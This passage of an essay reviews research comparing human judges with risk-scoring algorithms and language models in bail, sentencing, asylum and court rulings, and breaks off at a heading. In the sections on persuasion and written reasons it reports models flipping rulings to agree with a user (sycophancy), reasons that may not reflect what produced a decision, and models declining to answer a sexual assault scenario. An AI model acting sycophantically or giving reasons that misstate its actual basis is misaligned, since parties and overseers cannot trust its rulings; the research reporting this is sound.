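The same judge may also treat similar cases differently. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that American immigration judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an asylum claim if they had granted the one before. Courts usually take claims roughly in the order they arrive, so the strength of one claim should not predict the strength of the next. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. A judge who has just granted two claims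 may likewise suspect that the third is weak. They estimate that the order of cases changed about 2% of decisions. That effect is small beside the gap between judges in Miami, but it cannot be justified, because one claimant's story has no bearing on the next claimant's.

In experiments, judges also show anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter, roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9, and then propose a sentence. Those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a 3. Lawyers may take less care with an imaginary case than judges do with a real defendant, but real sentences show a similar effect. In Maryland, officials use a worksheet to calculate a recommended sentence. Shawn Bushway,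 Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) found errors in about a tenth of the recommendations, and the sentences partly followed the errors.

The best-known study of judges' errors is also one of the most disputed. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by judges on Israeli parole boards, who stopped twice a day to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the meal. The result became a standard example of how hunger or tiredness can determine whether a prisoner's request is granted.

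Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one jail before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win parole much less often, usually went last. Danziger's team answered that the pattern remained after accounting for lawyers. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed with simulations that sensible planning could produce much of the drop in approvals before breaks. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who expects a long case may leave it until after the break. The effect is also suspiciously large, since hunger and fatigue rarely change behaviour so much in other studies. Danziger's paper is weak evidence that judges refuse parole because they are hungry, and the argument that human judges are inconsistent is stronger without it.

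New York judges release a larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants, and some of that gap could reflect different rates of misconduct before trial. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the nearly random assignment of judges to estimate each group's true misconduct rate. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap came from judges treating white and Black defendants of similar risk differently.

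Judges may also use less information than they believe. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a 2001 experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. These findings weaken the claim that a judge considers the whole person while a nine-factor score cannot, but they don't prove that the decisions were bad, because simple rules can work surprisingly well. Some philosophers use evidence like this to argue that human reasoning is opaque as well.

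### People and machines with the same file

The simplest way to compare people with machines is to give both the same information and see which predicts better. Several papers, including *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), cite a review from 2000 that combined 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. The 2018 paper reports that machines were about 10% more accurate on average, but that people and machines did about equally well in the three studies of reoffending that tracked accuracy.

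Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) seemed to confirm that people and algorithms predict rearrest about equally well. They paid people online to read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, the Florida county in ProPublica's investigation, and to guess who would be arrested again within two years. The pooled guesses for each defendant were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial product. If people recruited online can match COMPAS, courts have little reason to buy it.

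Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether it was correct, so they could learn. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, participants predicted much less accurately than the algorithms. Algorithms also did better than people on three other datasets, and when both had more information. The later experiments are closer to a courtroom, because a judge gets no immediate feedback and has a long file.

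The experiments still do not closely resemble judges' work. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake except a small payment, and they never saw a defendant. Their files contained only facts relevant to risk, always in the same format, whereas a judge has to pick those facts out of police reports and victims' statements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an argument that such tidy files make human predictions look more accurate than they would be in court. But a judge has experience and may notice something useful that nobody wrote down. To find out which matters more, researchers have to study real decisions.

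### Why real decisions are hard to compare

Comparing machine predictions with judges' decisions is difficult, partly because researchers can find out whether a defendant came back to court only if a judge released them. They call this the selective labels problem, because judges' choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge releases 80 of them, and 16 of the 80, or 20%, miss a hearing. She jails the other 20 because of things she saw in court, such as a threat muttered at a witness. An analyst who has only the paper records might assume that 20% of these would also have missed a hearing. If the true figure is 60%, an algorithm that released all 100 would lead to 28 missed hearings instead of the 20 the analyst expected, so the study would overstate the algorithm's performance.

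Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Many methods also require every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants have no such chance, for example because they are ineligible for bail. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no similar defendants who were released and whose behaviour could be used to estimate the missing outcomes.

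Judges may also care about outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge may release a mother who is fairly likely to miss a hearing because her children would otherwise go into care, or jail a man who is certain to attend because he might hurt his wife. Both decisions would count as mistakes if they were compared with predictions of missed hearings alone. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the comparison leaves out something that the judge values. It is worst in sentencing, where punishment for past conduct may matter more than any forecast. Researchers also see only the judge's decision, and have to guess what the judge expected.

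### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the most influential attempt to get around both problems. It studies bail decisions in New York City, partly because state law required judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Judges could still care about other things, but the law makes a comparison based on missed hearings much fairer there than elsewhere.

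The researchers first built the algorithm, using records from 2008 to 2013 and a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The algorithm learned from released defendants, whose outcomes were known. It used facts the judge had at the hearing, such as the current charge and past record, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

Judges released defendants whom the program rated at 75% risk nearly as often as those it rated at 48%, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people whose latest offence was minor, and treated low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous.

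These patterns suggest that judges made mistakes, but they could also mean that the judges had information the program lacked. The third step addressed this possibility by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others.

Suppose that lenient judges and strict judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 180 miss a hearing. The strict judges release 800, of whom 150 miss a hearing. Researchers then use the algorithm to pick the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among the 900 whom the lenient judges released, and count those 100 as jailed. If 55 of them had missed a hearing, 125 missed hearings remain. The result is 800 people released out of 1,000, the same as under the strict judges, but with 125 missed hearings instead of 150. The researchers don't have to guess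 any outcomes, because the lenient judges released all 900 people.

This comparison assumes that the two sets of judges receive similar defendants, which random assignment should ensure, and that they are about equally good at spotting things that are not in the file. If the lenient judges were unusually skilled at picking the 100 people they did jail, some of the improvement attributed to the algorithm would be due to their skill. The method can test what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge, but not what happens when it releases someone whom even lenient judges jailed.

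The best-known results come from a fourth step, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases those with the lowest risk, including some whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used released defendants with similar records to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, then tried different assumptions about how much riskier the jailed defendants might have been than the released ones. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

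"Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so a 24.7% reduction is mainly a reduction in missed hearings. A city could achieve either of the two figures, but not both. Both assume that the algorithm's ranking decides every case and that defendants behave as they did before, which is not how any court uses such a tool. They do not measure what happens when a judge sees a score and can ignore it.

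The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting missed hearings, and it did better than the judges. Such a model learns what judges usually do with a certain kind of defendant and leaves out what varies between hearings, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's manner. If those variations had mostly reflected useful knowledge, removing them would have made the decisions worse. At least some of them must therefore have been noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases.

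### Which judges make mistakes

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asked how much one can prove about judges' errors with weaker assumptions. The earlier study pooled all the judges' decisions, which amounts to assuming that the judges share the same values and are equally good at noticing things outside the file. A judge who thinks jail is very harmful and one who thinks it does little damage could make different decisions without either misjudging the risk.

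Rambachan therefore tested each New York judge separately, assuming they could have almost any values and any private knowledge. He had to restrict their values somewhat, because unlimited values could justify any decision. For example, he assumed that a defendant's race might affect how much a judge wanted to release the defendant, while past missed hearings affected only the judge's forecast.

The test checks whether a judge released people who were riskier than those the judge jailed. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with a long record of missed hearings, and 50% of them miss another. The same judge jails some defendants of the same race with a short record, of whom at most 40% would have missed a hearing, based on what happened when more lenient judges released many similar people. A judge who predicted risk accurately would jail people above some level of risk and release people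 below it, so the people released could not be riskier on average than the people jailed. If they are, the judge has misjudged the risk, whatever the cutoff was and whatever the judge saw in the courtroom.

At least 20% of the judges made mistakes that no permitted set of values or private knowledge could explain. The true share may be higher, because the test catches only mistakes of this kind. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider predicting risk extremely hard for anyone, because people struggle to reason with probabilities even after years as a judge. The mistakes were concentrated among people who were predictably very safe or very risky, and judges reacted too little to the difference between the two groups.

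Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm. When the algorithm took over only the decisions at the ends of the scale where judges had made provable mistakes, the results were never worse than the judges'. They improved by up to 20% on a measure that combined missed hearings with the number of people detained and assumed the worst about the missing outcomes. When the algorithm took over every decision, the result depended on the weight given to missed hearings relative to detention. With some weightings, the algorithm did up to 25% worse than the judges.

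These findings cover the same city and years as the 24.7% and 41.9% estimates. They don't contradict the earlier simulation, which estimated what an algorithm might achieve, while Rambachan estimated what it would achieve if the unknown outcomes turned out badly. Anyone who wants to replace judges needs Rambachan's estimate too, because a city can't control how people behave if it releases those whom judges would have jailed.

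### A tool that did worse than the judge

The New York algorithm was an experiment, and no court was using it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the PSA, which many American courts do use. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at the first hearing whether a defendant may leave on a written promise to return, called a signature bond, or must first deposit cash. The researchers ran a randomised trial in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The computer calculated a recommendation either way, so they could compare it with decisions that the judge made without it:

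| | PSA recommended a signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ordered a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge ordered cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge required cash bail in about 25% of these 943 cases, and following the PSA would have meant requiring it in about 36%. The two differed in 284 cases, and the PSA was harsher in 195 of them.

No defendant's bail was decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers could not directly measure how accurate it would have been, but they could set limits. Where the PSA and the judge agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those cases cancel out. In the 195 cases where only the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge had released the defendant on a signature, so the outcomes are known. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of these defendants missed a hearing. The PSA was then wrong about 155 people and the judge about 40. In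 the other 89 disagreements, the judge required cash bail, so it is unknown what the defendants would have done if released on a signature. Even if the PSA was right about all 89, the judge would have made 129 errors across the disagreements, compared with the PSA's 155. The researchers' actual method also uses the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, which narrows the range further.

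Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed hearings and new violent crime, whether or not the judge saw its advice. Most of the extra errors were false positives, in which the PSA recommended cash bail for people who would have done nothing wrong if released on a signature bond. A language model also did worse than the judge.

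This does not prove that judges are better forecasters. The recommendation combines the PSA's scores with a formula that reflects the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. A strict formula will produce many false positives even when the scores are excellent, and the county could loosen it without changing the scores. The main comparison also treats a needless cash bail order and a missed crime as equally bad. When few defendants commit a violent crime, this weighting favours whoever releases more people, just as raw accuracy favours a program that labels everyone low risk. Someone who thinks one violent crime is worse than ten needless bail orders might rank the judge and the PSA differently. Cash bail is also an imperfect stand-in for jail, since some defendants pay it and go home.

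The study tested the tool and formula that a real county would have used. If Dane County had replaced the judge with them, more people would have had to post cash bail and, by the study's count, there would have been more mistakes overall. Defenders of risk scores often promise less cash bail and fewer mistakes.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the result as shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. Many legislators might have counted that as a success, since they had mainly wanted to imprison fewer people. But the simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score whom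 judges had released. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of them, the increase in reoffending would be larger than the simulation found.

### Where a machine has an advantage

The studies tested different systems. The New York algorithm learned from a very large set of local cases, while the PSA uses nine facts and comes with a policy chosen by local officials. Virginia used its score to carry out a law that aimed to reduce imprisonment. Gains from one system may not carry over to another, so a court that wants to buy a tool needs evidence of how that tool performs with the court's own defendants and threshold.

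Bail judges seem to misjudge some people at the extremes of risk. The pooled analysis of New York found this, and so did Rambachan's test of individual judges, which made far fewer assumptions. An algorithm could help in these cases, especially with very low-risk defendants whom judges jail because the charge sounds serious. The evidence for letting an algorithm decide every bail case is much weaker, since the results depend on outcomes nobody has seen and on how one weighs jailing people against missed hearings. None of these studies compares a machine with a judge on what punishment an offender deserves.

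Machines have a clearer advantage in consistency. A program with fixed settings gives the same answer to two people with the same file, regardless of the courtroom or the previous case. The Colombians' outcomes in Miami would have depended on the program's threshold instead of on which judge they were assigned. However, a program as strict as the judge with the 5% grant rate would have refused 95% of them. Its mistakes would also have affected every claimant, whereas a claimant in Miami had at least some chance of a more generous judge.

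Nobody has shown that a machine makes better asylum decisions than people do, and it is hard to see how anyone could when the outcomes are missing. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, argues that software might reduce arbitrariness by revealing patterns that individual caseworkers cannot see, but could copy human bias if developers train it on past decisions. Software trained to imitate all of Miami's judges, as the New York model imitated judges there, would probably remove much of the difference between them, but it would keep any mistake that most of them shared. Researchers could confirm that the New York model was an improvement by checking who came back to court, but they would have no such check for asylum claims.

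Courts and agencies can also reduce inconsistency without software. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended more thorough training and more independent appeals, and suggested that training and supervision might explain why some asylum offices were already much more consistent than others. In Switzerland, a claimant before a panel depended less on any single judge, despite the chair's power. These remedies cost more than a program would, since each panel needs three judges. They could still leave shared mistakes in place, but a claimant could try to persuade a person that a mistake had been made.

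## Language models that decide legal cases

A defendant can correct the facts behind a risk score but has little else to dispute, because the score comes without reasoning. A language model's output can look much more like a judgment, since a model given a case file can set out the facts, state the legal test, answer both sides' arguments and name a winner. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim et al., 2026) discusses "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the opinion while a human judge remains in control of the decision and responsible for it. Most experimenters leave out the judge to see what the model would decide alone.

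Such a ruling is harder to check than a prediction. A court can see whether someone predicted to miss a hearing did miss it, but no later event shows whether a judge was right to call a ban on a protest "necessary". Researchers therefore compare the model's answer with the real court's decision, the answer that a clear rule dictates, the answers of people who read the same file, or the model's own answer on another run. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed asking whether the written opinion persuades expert readers. None of these tests proves that a ruling is right. For example, a real court can be mistaken, and a model can make the same mistake on every run.

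### Law and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came in four versions, which varied by whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question) or departed from it.

Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy for the defendant, much like those of law students who had done the same exercise. Sympathy did influence the human judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules without regard to whether the result seems fair.

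Posner described a later experiment in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Participants acted as judges in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than GPT-4o, gave the legally correct answer every time.

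This is good evidence that models can apply a known rule to tidy facts more reliably than judges do. But the question was technical, and the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. They accept that this can be unfair to judges when the law sets a flexible standard, because a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using discretion the law allows.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

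Whether rigidity is a fault depends on the case. A claimant whose nationality or manner puts judges off might do better before a formalist. But suppose the law bars any appeal filed after 14 days, and a man in immigration detention files on day 15 because the centre's fax machine broke. A judge might look for a lawful way to hear him, while a model instructed to follow the law would probably turn him away. The person who writes the instruction therefore makes a choice that affects every case, much like the official who sets a threshold for a risk score. Posner noted in his lecture that law students are also rigid, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

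Models can come closer to human judgment when the legal question is what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models and to human participants, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the human ones.

### Biases that models share with people

A model that ignores sympathy when it applies a rule may still favour some people when the question is more open. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested the Instant and Thinking versions of ChatGPT 5, along with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. She looked for the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who breaks it in one of the two versions. People rate the student's character about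 half a point higher, on a nine-point scale, when the iPad is broken. The models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

Liu also tested the halo effect, in which prestige influences judgments that have nothing to do with it. When people set the awards, prestigious companies paid about three times as much for discrimination as ordinary ones. Gemini's awards had the same ratio, while the other four models' ratios ranged from about 1.6 to 2.1. The models also gave less weight than people do to whether an expert witness came from a famous university. The study collected only ten answers per version of each story, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Some models also refused to answer. In a story about sexual assault, which criminal courts regularly deal with, three of the five gave no usable rating for the version in which the victim had never consented.

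The order of the evidence affects models' judgments as well as people's. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had already rated the defendants' guilt from 1 to 10, giving higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. GPT-4o showed the same effect, and the newer GPT-5.2 showed a smaller one.

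GPT-4o also gave higher final ratings when the researchers had asked it for an interim rating halfway through. A court that used a model for preliminary screening and again for the verdict could therefore make a guilty verdict more likely without any new evidence. Better instructions did not remove these effects. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully slightly reduced the effect of order, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it.

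### Judging the quality of a ruling

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states. They gave the model the court's summary of the facts and had it write an assessment and a decision. One set of instructions was basic, another gave an expert's step-by-step method, and a third had the model work out a method from the court's own guide.

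GPT-5.4 reached the court's result in 17 or 18 of 22 cases, depending on the instructions. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well.

Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, then compared the model's reasoning with the court's and rated its completeness from 1 to 5. The average scores were about 4 to 4.5. The researchers nevertheless call the reasoning shallow. In one case, for example, Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts or photocopies from a prisoner, and the court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point. It also wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful, which would have decided the case, but moved on to the next step without stating a conclusion. Completeness scores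 were nearly the same whether the model reached the court's result (4.27 on average) or not (4.20).

Raina and colleagues also had three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, grade the same work. On completeness, the models agreed with one another much more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33.

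The students' figure is low partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 and were within a point of one another 87% of the time, which left little variation for anyone else's grades to match. Because the graders were students, the result also does not show that the models disagree with experienced judges. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of how well models write appeal judgments, reports a more favourable result. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and their scores correlated with a model evaluator's at between 0.45 and 0.77. Still, if a court used one model to check another's rulings, their agreement would prove little, because both might make the same mistake.

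### Persuasion by advocates

A judge should be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how language models handle this. They used 15 appeals that had split the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. The researchers then used 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each party, then named a winner.

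The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the judge was one of the largest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63%. The gap was widest when the best advocate faced the worst, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. In those pairings, the best advocate won about 63% of the time with the least persuadable judge and 90% with a DeepSeek model as judge.

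Some of the advocate's influence on a model may be proper, since a stronger argument may contain better law. When the researchers showed an advocate the arguments that the real lawyers had made, it beat an identical advocate without them in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The artificial judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed. The graduates also disagreed with each other on 80 of 180 pairs, so persuasiveness is partly subjective. No human judges took part, so the study cannot show whether models are more easily swayed than people. If a model favours the better advocate, people with a poor lawyer or none lose out, and in criminal and asylum cases that is often the person whose liberty is at stake.

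Resistance to persuasion is not always a good sign. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 nano, a small model, was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocate. But when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its decision in 58% of cases, compared with 11% to 18% for the largest models from the three American companies. The advocate's quality had little effect on GPT-5 nano because the model could hardly tell the better argument from the worse one.

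In a further test, each model first decided a case with no arguments, and the researchers then gave it an argument for the other side. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when they gave the argument in a new conversation, but 55% of the time when the conversation included its first ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was less likely to change its answer when the conversation included its first ruling. An official who disliked a draft ruling might therefore be able to get the opposite one by arguing with the model, though how easily would depend on which model the authority used.

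### Repeated runs, rewording and new versions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended algorithms partly because they are free of noise. This is true of a points-based score, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare models to a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. They used OpenAI's o1 model to summarize each of 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, in three paragraphs of facts and one of arguments for each side. They then put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, set to zero.

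| Model | Questions with inconsistent answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The companies do not disclose enough for anyone to be sure of the cause. One possibility is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and that word affects the rest of the ruling.

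The models are usually more stable than these percentages suggest. One different answer in 20 was enough to count a question as inconsistent, and GPT-4o and Gemini often gave nearly unanimous answers. The questions had also divided real judges, so another human panel might have reached a different decision too. Posner accepts that some cases are close calls, but told his audience he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

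Newer models are more consistent. In Suttle and Lillis's test of 15 cases, including five of these American ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time when given only the facts and the legal question. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Opus gave virtually identical marks when it scored the same Thai bar exam essays three times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not, even at a temperature of zero. Outside law, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of a model evaluator's verdicts changed on an identical rerun, although the two chatbots it was comparing were closely matched.

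Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found far less noise in models than in people. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Models are very consistent when a rule points clearly to one answer, as in the car accident case. They vary more when the arguments are balanced or when they have to choose a number. In Liu's discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million on the same facts. Bail conditions, prison terms and close asylum claims look more like the questions on which models vary than like the car accident case.

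A court could run each case many times and take the majority answer. This would reduce the variation between runs, but it would not help if the answer depended on the wording of the request. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as evaluators on general tasks, not legal ones. Rewording the request reduced agreement in all four kinds of task, even after allowing for variation between identical runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a model can become more stable on repeated runs while becoming less stable under rewording. A vendor's claim that its product always gives the same answer to the same request would therefore not rule out sensitivity to wording. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examines the use of models to interpret statutes and contracts, and concludes that the models are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

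The choice of model can strongly affect the outcome. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked various models whether a company should break a contract when paying compensation would cost less than keeping its promise. On identical facts, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Telling the models to act as a lawyer made some more likely to recommend it and others less likely. Two courts that bought different products could therefore disagree as widely as some human judges do.

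The same court could also change its approach unintentionally, because companies often replace their models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during Suttle and Lillis's study, so they had to finish it with version 3.1. A court could avoid this by using an open-weight model, which it can download and keep unchanged, but the large open-weight models in their study were easier to persuade than the best proprietary ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may be steadier still. Someone would have to repeat the tests for each new version before a court could rely on it.

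### Written reasons and actual causes

Unlike a risk score, a ruling written by a language model includes reasons, but those reasons can be well argued and still not show what produced the result.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties on the same question. The expert found nothing unsound in any of the answers. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models wrote that it did when they struck the restriction down and that it did not when they upheld it.

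If one of these rulings refused an asylum claim, the claimant could not learn from its reasons why she lost, however coherent they were, because the model could have written an equally coherent grant from the same file. The models in this experiment wrote their analysis before they named a winner, so the analysis may well have led to the result. But she could not tell from the ruling why the analysis went against her this time, and the cause might be a rounding difference in a data centre.

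Irrelevant influences on a ruling are also unlikely to appear in its text. Suttle and Lillis could tell that the order of the arguments had changed a result only because they ran the case both ways. A losing party would have only one ruling, which would presumably discuss the law and not the order of the arguments. The researchers also noticed that a model's last line occasionally named the party that its own reasoning seemed to reject.

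Much of the model's reasoning is also hidden. Before GPT-5.4 wrote its assessment of each human rights case, it generated an average of between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (fragments of words) of internal reasoning, more than the assessment itself contained. OpenAI charges for this text but releases at most a short summary, which was empty in half of the cases when the model was given the basic instructions. Raina and colleagues therefore warn that the reasons stated in a fluent assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision. Publishing the hidden text would help, but the model wrote that text too, and it is not a record of the underlying calculations.

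Posner made a similar point in his lecture, but he does not think human judges are fully open either. Their published opinions give what he calls the official story, which may differ from how they reached the decision, and models learn to write from those opinions. The philosopher John Tasioulas has objected to reasons that a machine supplies only after the fact, and the same objection may apply to some judges' reasons. Having to give reasons does seem to affect what people decide, however. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons affected the human participants' decisions but made little difference to the models'.

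## The argument that good results are enough

The reasons in a language model's ruling may not be what caused the result, but the result could still be right more often than a judge's. Several legal scholars think this would be enough to let a machine decide. Their arguments fit together as follows:

1. Courts and immigration authorities make decisions about people's liberty in order to reach the right result. They should detain the people whom the law requires them to detain, protect those who would face persecution, and leave everyone else alone.
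2. Hearings, oaths and human judges matter only because they help to produce right results.
3. An authority should therefore use whichever method makes fewer and less serious mistakes.
4. For some decisions, a machine makes fewer and less serious mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide, or soon will.
5. A machine also decides sooner, and waiting harms people even when the result is right.
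6. An authority should therefore let a machine make those decisions.

The most controversial step is the claim that procedures matter only for their results. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, comes close to it with what he calls "outcome-thinking". According to Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Susskind urges people to look at the benefits professionals bring, not at how they work. He describes an "AI fallacy", the assumption that a machine can do a person's job only by copying how the person does it. A program might reach decisions as good as a judge's by searching huge amounts of data, without reasoning like a judge. Susskind is right that this is possible, but it shows only that a different method can produce good results, which someone who thinks the method also matters can accept.

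Cass Sunstein's work supports the claim that machines make fewer mistakes. With Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, he distinguishes three kinds of noise, or unwanted variation in judgment. A judge may be harsher after their football team loses, some judges are generally harsher than others, and some are harsh only towards certain kinds of defendant. A fixed formula removes all three. In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), Sunstein argues that this prevents unequal treatment as well as errors, but he warns that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data reflect it.

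Algorithms can also expose biases that nobody had noticed. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein describes research by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan on defendants' police photographs. Even after allowing for race and other characteristics, judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed or had wide faces.

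Sunstein accepts some limits. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, he cited a study in which about 10% of judges beat an algorithm at bail decisions. The best judges seem to do so because they have private information and use it well, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025), but a defendant cannot choose to appear before one of them.

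### Volokh's contest

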